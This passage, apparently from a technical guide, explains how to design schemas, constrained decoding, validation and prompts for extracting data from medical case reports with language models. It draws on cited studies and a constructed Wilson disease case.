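Full text is harder to read, however. *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text* (Cohen, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) found that article bodies have longer sentences and much more material in parentheses than abstracts do. In a case report, the parentheses often hold a reference range, as in "ceruloplasmin 8 mg/dl (normal 20–40)", which gives a model three numbers to choose from. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), which tested medical question answering rather than extraction, found that most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, one by 24.8%, while the best models usually gained from full text. In *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype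 extraction*, several newer models exceeded 90% accuracy on full-text genetics papers, although they tended to overreport very common defects.

For a capable model, full text is the better default. If only the abstract is available, *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for systematic reviews, sensibly requires a field to be left empty unless the abstract answers it, because "silence in an abstract says nothing about what the full text reports". Each record should also show which text the model read. Otherwise an analyst will treat "not reported" the same way whether it came from a 200-word abstract or a complete article.

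### Discussions, tables and figures

When a discussion section describes other patients, a model can easily assign their values to the wrong patient. Suppose the report on the 34-year-old woman continued: "A 19-year-old man with similar findings received penicillamine 1 g daily and died within a month." The woman's dose is missing, so a model might enter the man's 1 g. A quotation check would accept this value because the passage occurs in the source. General statements can also cause errors. A model could record Kayser-Fleischer rings as "present" based only on the statement "Most patients with neurological disease have Kayser-Fleischer rings."

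The simplest protection is to give the model only the case presentation, which a program can usually find by its subheading. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. For CaseReportBench, Zhang and colleagues had models look for each clinical category either only in sections with a matching subheading or in the whole report. The best model's similarity to the expert answers was almost the same either way (56.4% and 56.5%, respectively), and filtering cut computing time by 6.2%. Zhang and colleagues think filtering made little difference because most of the text had only a single subheading. The comparison doesn't show that including the discussion section is harmless.

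Dropping the discussion can lose information, because authors sometimes put a genetic result or later follow-up there. A project can extract from the case presentation first, then search the discussion only for fields that are still unfilled, and mark anything found there for an expert to check.

Some articles describe several patients, which creates the same risk within the case presentation. *MMRareBench* (Ning et al., 2026), a benchmark built from rare-disease case reports, kept only single-patient reports. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, prompts the model to find the boundaries between cases, extract only the one requested, and return a fixed message if it can't isolate that case. A person who sees the message can then split the article by hand.

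Tables and figures are easy to lose by accident. *OpenExtract* (2026), an open-source extraction tool, misses information in both because it reads only running text. In a case report, a table often holds the laboratory results over time. A model that never receives the table will answer "not reported" for a ceruloplasmin value that the article contains, which is correct given its input but leaves the value out of the dataset. Scrambling the columns during conversion to text can be worse, because a value may end up beside the wrong date or test.

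Figures can also contain information to extract. The items in MMRareBench have 4.5 images on average. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) found that in genetics papers, figures and supplementary files often contain evidence that no single sentence of the main text states. The prompt in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026) lets the model record what the authors write about a figure, but not interpret the image. This rule loses some findings, but a reviewer can check every value it keeps against a sentence in the text.

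### One question per field

A field should cover one fact about one person in one time frame. In the constructed case, "Liver failure" is ambiguous because it could refer to the patient or her brother, and to the present or any time. Wording the field as "Did the patient have liver failure at any time?" makes it much less likely that the brother's death will end up in her record.

Overlapping fields cause a related problem. Reichenpfader and colleagues had a model design the schema as well, and it produced three fields for age and two differently worded questions about where the primary tumour was. Two doctors approved only 19 of its 53 fields on every criterion. One field for tumour size allowed both measurements and the word "Large". A better design has one field for the number and another for the case report's description. If the schema accepts only a number, the model has nowhere to record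 that the constructed patient's ceruloplasmin was "low", and is more likely to invent a value such as 12 mg/dl.

**Units.** In the sarcoma data, 1,354 of the 2,578 extracted tumour sizes failed the rules for reading them as a value in centimetres. It is safer to have the model copy the number and unit as printed and let a program convert them, because the original remains available if the conversion is wrong.

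**Time.** A field's name should specify when the value was measured, such as "first ceruloplasmin before treatment" instead of "ceruloplasmin", depending on what the study needs. The model audited in *Dementia-R1* sometimes assigned a score to the wrong visit when one note contained results from several dates. For projects that need a full timeline, *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (Noroozizadeh and Weiss, 2025) provides a workable set of rules. Admission is hour 0, earlier events have negative times, and each finding is recorded at the time it started, so a "three-day history of fever" becomes −72. The rules also split joined findings, so "metastases in liver and pancreas" becomes two entries. On 40 case reports, GPT-5 recovered 93% of the findings that clinicians had marked, with a median timing error of 4 hours.

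Many reports give only approximate dates. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) describes notes that place an injury "about a decade ago". The human annotators recorded an approximate date, but the program recorded nothing. A date field therefore needs to accept approximate dates and mark them as approximate. Otherwise, the model must either omit the date or enter one that is more precise than the report supports.

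**Findings about relatives.** *RDMA* (2025), a system for finding rare diseases in hospital records, instructs the model to ignore negative findings, normal findings and family history. This is reasonable for listing a patient's abnormalities, but in the constructed case it would discard the denied fever and the brother's death, and the death is a clue to an inherited disease. Giving relatives their own fields keeps the family history and gives the model a correct place to put it.

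### Closed lists and four answers

A field can accept free text or limit the model to a closed list of answers. Answers from a closed list are easier to count, but the model has to interpret the case report to choose one. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, found that a model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of closed-list answers and 80.0% of free-text answers. These fields differed in content as well as format, so the closed lists may not have caused the lower score. But a wrong choice from a closed list is harder for software to detect than an impossible date, because it is still one of the permitted answers.

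For a clinical finding, the list should contain four answers. Here they are for fever:

| Answer | When to use it | Constructed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Present | the text affirms the finding | "She had a fever of 39 °C." |
| Absent | the text denies the finding | "She denied fever." |
| Unclear | the text mentions it but doesn't settle it | "She may have had a fever at home." |
| Not reported | the text is silent | none |

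The answer "unclear" keeps doubtful statements out of the other three answers and gives the expert reviewer a list of passages to read. Without it, a model has to record "may have had" as a yes or a no. Many schemas permit even fewer answers. In CaseReportBench, the model returns an empty list if a category has no information, so a finding that the model overlooked looks the same as one that is not in the report.

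Technical failures also need their own code, which the program should write rather than the model. In the sarcoma study, 21% of abstracts had at least one field that the software couldn't fill, most often because the model's supporting quotation did not occur in the abstract. Reichenpfader and colleagues recommend separating such failures from negative findings and from information missing from the text. If all three appear as blanks, nobody can tell which fields to run again.

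If the list of permitted answers has no option for "not reported", the model will almost certainly record false values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured output from images, shows how this can happen. Its prompt tells the model to fill in any required value it can't find with the schema's default or, if there is none, the first permitted value. This keeps the output valid, which such a test needs. In a medical schema that offers only "present" and "absent", in that order, the same rule would record Kayser-Fleischer rings as present in every patient whose case report doesn't mention the eyes.

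This schema applies these principles to part of the constructed case. "Four answers" means the list above. Where the schema expects a number, null (the JSON value for an empty field) means "not reported".

| Field | Question | Permitted answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age_years` | How old was the patient at presentation? | number or null | 34 |
| `fever` | Did the patient have a fever during this illness, before treatment? | four answers | absent |
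| `patient_liver_failure` | Did the patient have liver failure at any time? | four answers | not reported |
| `kf_rings` | Did the patient have Kayser-Fleischer rings? | four answers | not reported |
| `ceruloplasmin_value` | What was the first value before treatment? | number or null | null |
| `ceruloplasmin_unit` | In which unit do the authors give it? | mg/dl, mg/l, other, not reported | not reported |
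| `ceruloplasmin_level` | How do the authors describe it? | low, normal, high, unclear, not reported | low |
| `diagnosis` | Which diagnosis do the authors state for the patient? | text or "not reported" | not reported |
| `penicillamine_dose` | What was the patient's starting dose, as written? | text or "not reported" | not reported |
| `relatives` | For each relative: relation, stated diagnosis, cause of death, age at death? | list, may be empty | brother; not reported; liver failure; 19 |

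### PhantomFill: what required fields do

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what 13 models do when a form has no place for "I don't know". He asked them questions that the input could not answer and changed only the reply format.

The main inputs were 40 social media posts with engagement figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. Any specific description was an invention, because the input contained nothing that anyone had written in response. There were three output conditions:

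- **Free text:** the model answered in two to four sentences and could simply point out that the information was missing.
- **JSON with an escape value:** every field could stay unanswered, with "insufficient_evidence" in closed lists and null elsewhere.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quotation. No field had an answer for missing evidence.

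A program scored the JSON replies by checking whether the fields contained specific values. A second language model judged the free text, and its verdicts matched those of a stronger judge 93% of the time. Nine of the tested models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and had 0.8 to 26 billion parameters. The other four were commercial. The table gives the share of replies with invented content, from at least 40 runs per model and condition.

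| Model | Free text | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction in free text, never did with the escape value, and always did when the fields were required. Haiku's 0% is less useful than it looks because Haiku refused to produce the JSON in all 40 runs. Opus refused in 39 of 53. Refusing is better than inventing data, but an extraction program would record it as a failed run.

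Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination holds for GPT-5.5 but is too broad for most of the other models. Seven of the nine open-weight models already invented reactions in at least 88% of their free-text replies, so requiring fields could not raise that rate much. The escape value didn't help most of them either. Five open-weight models never used it for sentiment, themes or quotations in 40 runs each, even when software blocked any output outside the schema. Adding "not reported" to a schema is necessary, but a team still has to test whether its own model uses it.

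Usman also tried instructing the models not to infer sentiment and to state when no reaction data existed. In an earlier version of the task that used free text, this cut invented answers from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models he tested, including GPT-5.5, which still invented an answer every time. Phi-4, an open-weight model, went from 100% to 0% by returning null in every field, and Opus mostly avoided inventing answers with or without the instruction. He ran this part only ten times per model, so the rates are uncertain. Ten inventions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. Still, the results suggest that when a prompt forbids guessing but the schema requires an answer, models often follow the schema.

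The type of field matters too. In a second test, Usman used 20 customer support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. With required fields, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20, because the closed list had no neutral option. It invented no quotations, and wrote "no quote available" in the text field instead. A schema check should therefore start with required closed lists.

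Usman expects medical records to give the same result but did not test any medical text. Part of the finding applies to medical records by simple logic, because if the permitted answers are "present" and "absent" and the report has no information for that field, neither answer is supported. The rates don't transfer, since they differed even between his two subjects. Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of runs but never invented a customer's words.

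Models seem to use an escape value more often when they fill in clinical forms. In the Turin study by Kaczmarek and colleagues, every field allowed "unknown", and the Llama 3 model filled in only about 6% of the fields that the text gave no information for. A similar Llama model in PhantomFill invented content in 100% of replies despite the escape value. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because PhantomFill counted whole replies and the Turin study counted single fields. PhantomFill's inputs were also designed to elicit invented content, with thousands of likes that suggested a reaction. A comparable clinical field would be one where the rest of the report suggests an answer, such as corneal rings in a patient with low ceruloplasmin who takes penicillamine. The Turin figure averages 134 mostly unrelated fields, so it is weak evidence of how a model would handle such a field.

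### Telling "no" from "not documented"

Even when a schema offers the right options, models don't apply them consistently. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* tested this on American hospital discharge summaries. Its schema had 17 fields, such as whether the patient lived alone or had an acute kidney injury, and each could be "yes", "no" or "not documented". Three prompts used this schema. One explained the task in prose, one told the model to find evidence before answering, and one was a questionnaire. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano ran all three.

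On 6,500 summaries, the small model's answers differed between prompts 24,523 times:

| Disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| "No" against "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" against "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" against "no" | 1.9% |

The prompts rarely led to opposite answers. Most of the disagreement was about whether the text denied something or didn't mention it, although all three prompts stated that silence does not mean "no". The questionnaire even included a long warning against overusing "no", added after an early version overused it.

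Some of the inconsistency probably came from the prompts. For a patient with acute delirium but no history of dementia, the prose prompt gives "no" for chronic cognitive impairment, while the evidence-first prompt accepts either "no" or "not documented". Cognitive impairment was also one of the fields where the choice between these two answers caused the most disagreement. A team can avoid such conflicts between prompts by writing one rule for each field and testing it on awkward cases.

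The study then merged "no" and "not documented" into a single answer, "not yes", which left 7,688 disagreements. This only relabelled answers the model had already given, so it necessarily removed every disagreement between the two merged categories. It doesn't show how the model would behave if the schema offered only two answers from the start. On a subset of 1,500 summaries, agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect), rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for the small model and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the large one.

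Merging makes the data look more reliable, but the researcher loses the negative findings. In the first section's 100 constructed reports of liver-type Wilson disease, 35 patients had rings, 25 did not, and 40 had no reported result. With separate answers, the frequency among patients with a reported result is 35/60, or 58%. The true frequency in all 100 patients must lie between 35%, if none of the 40 without a reported result had rings, and 75%, if all of them did. After merging, the table contains 35 "yes" and 65 "not yes". The researcher can no longer calculate the 58%, and the upper limit rises to 100%. Someone who reads "not yes" as "absent" will report 35%.

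It is better to keep the answers separate during extraction and merge them later if an analysis needs only confirmed findings, because a merged answer can't be split without another extraction. For a field where the distinction is important but unstable, the study suggests a separate question. For a case report, the schema could have one field for whether the text mentions the rings, followed by another for whether they were present.

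Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. With the same prompt, the small and large models agreed on the 17 fields with a kappa of only 0.32 to 0.43. The models also picked the main reason for admission from the study's closed list of 47. Switching models changed this choice in almost half of the summaries, while rewording the prompt for the large model changed it in about one in eight. Many of the small model's disagreements involved vague categories such as "other" or overlapping ones such as heart valve disease and "cardiac, other". The items in a long closed list need clear boundaries, and a project that changes models partway through should test its schema again.

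None of these figures measures accuracy, because the study had no expert answers to compare with. If three prompts all produce "Wilson disease" for the constructed patient, they agree perfectly but are all wrong under that schema's rules. Disagreement is still a useful warning that a field's value depends on the wording of the question.

### Testing a schema on a few reports

Human reviewers usually practise on a form before they use it. For the review of epidemic models described in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), they trained on the extraction form in a pilot phase, and the full extraction of 536 papers then took about a year. A model works faster, but an unclear field will produce errors in thousands of records before anyone notices. A pilot of about 20 reports can find many of these problems:

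1. **Pick difficult reports.** Include one with several patients, one with a long family history, one with its results in a table, and one that leaves most fields open. Random reports alone may miss these.
2. **Have two people fill in the form separately.** Where they disagree, rewrite the field's definition. Zhang and colleagues had to reconcile 422 answers between two specialists, mainly because the specialists had read the guidelines differently. For example, they disagreed on whether an ECG belonged under the heart or under laboratory tests and imaging. If experts can't agree on what a field means, a model's answer to it can't be scored.
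3. **Check every required field.** Each one needs an answer for silence, and each number needs a place for a description without a figure.
4. **Run the model and read the source wherever it differs from the agreed answers.** Count false fills and omissions separately for each field.
5. **Delete evidence and run it again.** Remove "She denied fever" from the constructed case, and the answer should change from "absent" to "not reported". Remove the age, and it should become null. This applies PhantomFill's method to the project's own reports, and it needs no extra expert labels because the team knows what it removed. The deleted fact must not appear anywhere else in the text.
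6. **Reword the prompt without changing the rules.** If a field switches between "absent" and "not reported", its definition needs work, or the field needs a separate question about whether the text mentions the finding.
7. **Fix the schema, then test it once on new reports.** The discharge-summary study used 150 notes to improve its prompts and kept another 150 for a single final test. Reports that helped to shape the schema will make it look better than it is.

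A pilot of this size can reveal design faults but can't show that fabrication is rare. If the 20 reports give no value for a total of 60 fields and the model leaves all of them blank, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-fill rate is still about 5%, by the rule of three.

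## Forcing the output into the schema

Strictly enforcing the schema on the model's output prevents missing brackets and misspelled field names, but it doesn't check whether the values are true. If the schema doesn't allow the correct answer, enforcement forces the model to give a wrong one.

### Four levels of enforcement

| Level | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schema described in the prompt | nothing | a sentence before the JSON, or a missing bracket |
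| JSON mode | output that a program can read as JSON | a field called `rings` instead of `kf_rings`, or the value "probably" |
| Constrained decoding against the full schema | the right fields, types and permitted values | "present" for rings that the report never mentions |
| Validator that rejects an answer and asks again | every accepted record passes the project's own checks | the same false "present", and records that never pass |

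JSON mode and constrained decoding guarantee this only if the model finishes. If it reaches its output limit halfway through, the record simply stops.

Projects can combine these levels. Amit Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that a constrained decoder can't enforce every rule, because rules that compare several fields can only be checked later by a validator. For the constructed patient, one such rule would require a unit with any ceruloplasmin number.

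### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, the software blocks every next token that would break the schema:

1. Before the run, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid output. After `"kf_rings":`, for example, the grammar allows only the permitted answers.
2. From the grammar, it works out which tokens may come next at each point. It can prepare these lists in advance, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so looking one up takes almost no time.
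3. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token, and repeats from step 3.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability is:

p′(v) = p(v) / Z if v is permitted, and 0 if it is blocked

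Suppose the model has read the constructed case and reached the field for Kayser-Fleischer rings. The probabilities below are illustrative and treat each answer as a single token.

| Answer | All three permitted | "Not reported" not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| not reported | 0.90 | 0 |
| present | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| absent | 0.03 | 0.30 |

In the last column, Z is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, so both remaining probabilities grow tenfold. The model gave the correct answer a high probability, but the format excluded it, so the table will now contain a correctly formatted but invented finding. Nothing in the stored value shows that it was invented.

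If the software always picks the most likely token, it will record "present" for every report that doesn't mention rings, which produces the inflated 75% frequency in the first section's example. If it instead picks at random using the new probabilities, it will record about 28 of the 40 such reports in that example as "present" and 12 as "absent". All 40 values would still be made up, even though the resulting frequency of 63% looks more plausible.

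A similar error can occur when the schema does permit the right answer but the prompt words it differently. Suppose the prompt tells the model to write "unknown", while the schema permits only "not reported", "present" and "absent". The model might give "unknown" a probability of 0.85, "not reported" 0.05, "present" 0.07 and "absent" 0.03. Blocking "unknown" raises "not reported" to 0.33, "present" to 0.47 and "absent" to 0.20, so "present" becomes the most likely answer. The prompt should therefore list the permitted answers exactly as they appear in the schema.

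### The Llama 2 study of 2024

Older open-weight models often needed a grammar to produce usable JSON. In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 to look for five signs of decompensated liver cirrhosis in 500 American hospital histories. They first asked for JSON in the prompt, but the output lacked brackets and contained characters that the parser couldn't read, so they imposed a grammar with llama.cpp, a program for running such models on modest hardware. For each sign, the model had to give an excerpt from the text, followed by true or false.

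Forcing the output into the schema fixed the format, but the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, still invented findings. It reported confusion in a patient whose history didn't mention it, and ascites (fluid in the abdomen) in an otherwise healthy woman with a suspicious kidney mass. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was 95% accurate on ascites, but only 44% of its positive answers were correct. Because only 20 of the 500 patients had ascites, its roughly 24 false positives outnumbered the 19 cases it found. Adding an example to the prompt raised the share of correct positive answers to 79%.

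The grammar didn't force these errors. "False" merged denied findings with unmentioned ones, so the model always had an acceptable answer for silence.

### Valid output with wrong values

Enforcing a schema improves the form of the output most in small models. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), enforcement raised the share of valid output from 79–93% to 100% for all five models. It corrected numbers written as text and values in the wrong place, but not cases where a model failed to follow the meaning of an instruction. Preparing a schema took only 4–8 milliseconds with the faster of two programs.

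Enforcing a schema can make a model's answers less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave short puzzles to three models with under 2 billion parameters and compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema. Enforcement raised valid output from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, although one of the three models improved. In a separate test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned requests into calendar entries. Both methods always produced valid output, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A similar error in a drug dose would pass any check of the output's format.

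The closest parallel to "not reported" comes from *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026). Lee asked three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose one of ten software tools for a request, or "None" if no tool was suitable. "None" was correct in half of the cases. Lee compared free writing with output restricted to the ten names and "None", in English and Korean. The restriction made the models more likely to pick a tool. Correct tool choices increased in all six combinations of model and language, but correct "None" answers fell in four, by up to 29.5 percentage points. Part of that drop came from limiting the answer to one line, which left no room for an explanation.

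Permitting "not reported" therefore doesn't ensure that a small model will use it, as Usman also found. Lee's exploratory analysis suggests a possible warning sign, the total probability the model gives to outputs the constraint blocks, which would be 0.90 in the rings example. Up to about 0.48, this figure didn't predict the harm, but above that the harm rose steeply. A project that runs its own model could log the figure for each closed-list field and send fields with high values to a reviewer.

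### Two studies that seem to disagree

*ExtractBench* (February 2026), which counts an extracted value as a hallucination when the reference is empty, tested six commercial models on 35 PDFs, including credit agreements, research papers and résumés. The schemas had 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output. Only 77 did with the providers' structured modes, which use constrained decoding.

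Although forcing the output into the schema guarantees valid output, it produced a net 30 fewer valid outputs than prompting, mainly because each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. All of them rejected the résumé schema, for which 26 of 42 attempts had succeeded with a prompt. The 369-field schema produced no valid output with either method.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. The table shows the share of fields that each model got right, with invalid output counted as wrong:

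| Model | Credit agreements, prompt | Credit agreements, structured | Research papers, prompt | Research papers, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |

The two Claude models are missing because their service couldn't open the credit agreements, and in structured mode they succeeded only on sports results.

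GPT-5 lost 17 points on credit agreements. The paper suggests that following a grammar may compete with attention to the document, but the other three models changed by less than 4 points on the same agreements. All four did better on research papers, probably because more of their output was complete. The comparison both introduced token blocking and moved the schema from the prompt to a setting of the service, so it can't show that blocking tokens made GPT-5 less accurate.

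Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, an October study subtitled "Harmful or Beneficial?", isolated that effect. They prove that constrained decoding can't make the correct answer less likely if two conditions hold. The prompt, requested format and any preceding reasoning must stay the same, and the schema must permit the correct answer. For an answer Y made of T tokens, the rescaling gives:

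P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability. When the schema doesn't permit "not reported", the second condition fails, and the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

Another practical limit of their proof is that an answer can become more likely without becoming the most likely. In the example with "unknown", the probability of "not reported" rises from 0.05 to 0.33, in line with the proof, but software that picks the most likely answer still records "present".

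Their experiments tested eleven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on maths problems and a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and format, enforcement matched or improved accuracy. The largest gain was 17.4 points, when enforcement limited Llama 3 8B's puzzle answers to exactly four letters. Enforcing the JSON format alone had not changed its score.

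The rule that answers must have four letters helps because every puzzle has a four-letter answer. A required dose field constrains the output in the same way, but many case reports don't give a dose, and for those the model would have to make one up.

Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence than *ExtractBench* on whether blocking tokens reduces accuracy, because they changed one thing at a time. But their schemas had only one or two fields, and they did not test medical text or questions without an answer. *ExtractBench* better shows what happens when a team sends a large schema to a commercial service. Its models are no longer the newest, and providers may have changed their limits, so a team should test its own schema before relying on structured mode.

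Ray's calendar result is harder to reconcile with the proof, since the model's output was already valid without enforcement. One possible explanation is that the grammar was stricter than the check, for example about spacing or field order, and blocked correct answers in the form the model was most likely to produce. The proof assumes a single correct sequence of tokens, so it doesn't cover that case.

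### Validators and retries

A validator checks a finished answer and prompts the model to try again if the answer fails. Amit Verma studied 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on general-knowledge and financial questions, with up to three retries. Of these attempts, 1,126 failed, most often (61%) because the model had wrapped its JSON in code-block markers.

Removing the marks is easy, but only 48% of those answers passed once Verma did so. The others broke another rule, usually a length limit, which the original error message hadn't mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the marks in all 475 of its first attempts. Retries repaired 451 of them. The final answers in the other 24 exceeded a length limit, and the model had been told about that limit at most twice. Verma therefore proposes removing the marks first, checking what remains and reporting the actual violation. He did not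 test whether this reduces retries.

He also didn't check whether any of the answers were true. As Ray notes, retries help with invalid JSON but don't fix wrong answers in valid JSON. Retries could also introduce wrong answers. If a validator rejects "not reported" for the penicillamine dose with an error saying the field needs a number, the model's easiest way to pass is to invent one. The error message should repeat that "not reported" is acceptable. The program should also keep the first attempt and flag any field that changes from "not reported" to a value during a retry.

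Resending the same prompt after a bad answer may achieve nothing. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026), which extracts claims from scientific papers, resends the identical prompt with settings that make the model's output deterministic, so its retries help with network faults rather than bad answers. After three failures, the program logs the item and leaves it out of the results.

### When to write freely first

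A capable model with a modest schema can usually produce the constrained record directly if every field allows "not reported", the prompt uses the same wording and the provider accepts the schema. Copying "412 U/L" into a field takes little reasoning. Writing notes first and then converting them into the record may work better for small models, and for any model that has to work out a timeline or choose between similar categories.

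In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this on maths, science and logic questions. For six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and the paper notes that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) attributes the loss to the decoder rather than the request, so a project should compare both methods on its own reports.

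The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. A method that uses fewer tokens lets the model write freely and then switches on the constraint for the final JSON. It added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B solved 75.8% of the maths problems, compared with 63.4% when it reasoned inside a JSON field. For the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was only two percentage points (93.9% and 91.9%).

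For the constructed patient, the notes might read: "Ceruloplasmin low, no number. No eye findings. Brother died of liver failure at 19." Converting them then mostly means matching each note to a field, though the schema still has to allow "not reported" as an answer. The notes can contain errors, so any later check has to compare the values with the case report itself.

If a provider rejects a large schema, the team can divide it by subject, for example into history, laboratory results and treatment. Smaller schemas should also make failures less likely, since output length predicted failure in *ExtractBench* better than document length did. However, the model then has to process the report once for each part.

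### Keeping failures out of "not reported"

Technical failures need their own code, separate from "not reported". In *ExtractBench*, 20 of the 103 failures with a prompt occurred because Anthropic's service didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. A program that filled such gaps with "not reported" would have indicated that these long agreements contained no information for any field.

Output limits cause the same problem. Luv Verma gave one model the same maths problems with different limits. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59% of the answers and the model scored 52%. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 93%. When he switched on the model's reasoning and kept the limit at 256, the reasoning used up all the tokens before the model could answer. A project that lets the model write notes first therefore needs a higher limit.

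A higher limit doesn't help if the model is stuck in a loop. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) found 31 unrecoverable JSON outputs from clinical notes, and all of them repeated text endlessly. In one type of loop, the model wrote "Hepatic dysfunction" over and over.

The parser's error message may not show why an output failed to parse. *templar* (2026), a study of radiology report templates, found that 115 of 409 outputs failed to parse, mostly because they were incomplete. When a model stopped writing one JSON record in the middle of a text value and started another, the parser reported an invalid control character. The log should therefore include the raw output and the reason generation stopped, as well as the error message.

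Programs can also create false "not reported" entries by default. Many look up a field by name and insert a preset value if the field is missing. If that value is "not reported" and the output breaks off after the fever field, the table will show the rings, diagnosis and dose as not reported. The program should accept "not reported" only if the model wrote it in a complete, valid record. Otherwise it should leave the value empty and store a separate status:

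| Status | What happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| answered | the record is complete and valid | check the values, including "not reported" |
| rejected | the service refused the schema or document | simplify the schema or split the document |
| truncated | the output reached its limit | look for repetition, then raise the limit and rerun |
| no data | the model refused or returned nothing | read the reply and look for required fields without a way out |
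| invalid | the last retry failed | have a person extract the record |

Each entry also needs the attempt number and the versions of the model, prompt, schema and software. Luv Verma cites a 2026 survey in which the same model's score on maths problems varied by 16.6 points depending on which of five programs ran it.

An analyst can then avoid counting technical failures as reports that lack the information. Rerunning the failed extractions is better than excluding those reports, because long reports with many findings are probably the most likely to reach an output limit, and a dataset without them would over-represent simpler cases.

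## Writing the instructions in the prompt

When the schema permits "not reported", the instructions in the prompt influence whether the model uses that answer, but they don't guarantee it. PhantomFill showed that required fields can override them. Most extraction prompts combine a few common constraints, such as using only the supplied text and leaving a field empty when the text doesn't contain the information. Each constraint reduces one kind of error, but most can also make the model leave out information that the case report contains. There is little evidence on any single constraint because studies tend to change several at once and few count fabricated values separately.

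### A prompt for the constructed case

This prompt uses the ten schema fields for the 34-year-old woman. Both the prompt and the patient are invented, so a project would have to test the prompt on its own reports.

```text
Fill in the ten fields from the case report at the end.

1. Use only the case report. You may use medical knowledge to
   understand its words, but not to add facts.
2. Copy "diagnosis" and "penicillamine_dose" word for word.
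3. Do not infer a diagnosis from symptoms, test results or drugs.
   You may turn number words into digits and replace synonyms
   of "low", "normal" and "high" with those words.
4. The patient is the person whose case the authors present.
   Findings about relatives belong only in "relatives".
5. For fever, patient_liver_failure and kf_rings, answer
   "present" if the text affirms the finding,
   "absent" if the text denies it,
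   "unclear" if the text mentions it but doesn't settle it,
   "not reported" if the text doesn't mention it.
6. If the text gives no number, answer null. For any other
   missing detail, answer "not reported". Both are correct
   answers, but search the whole case report first.

FIELDS: [each field's question and permitted answers]

EXAMPLE (invented; never reuse its values)
Text: A 51-year-old man had had a tremor for a year. He may have
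had a fever at the start. His father has Parkinson's disease.
An eye examination showed no Kayser-Fleischer rings.
Ceruloplasmin was 28 mg/dl.
Answer: {"age_years": 51, "fever": "unclear",
"patient_liver_failure": "not reported", "kf_rings": "absent",
"ceruloplasmin_value": 28, "ceruloplasmin_unit": "mg/dl",
"ceruloplasmin_level": "not reported",
"diagnosis": "not reported",
"penicillamine_dose": "not reported",
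"relatives": [{"relation": "father",
"diagnosis": "Parkinson's disease",
"cause_of_death": "not reported", "age_at_death": null}]}

CASE REPORT: [text]
```

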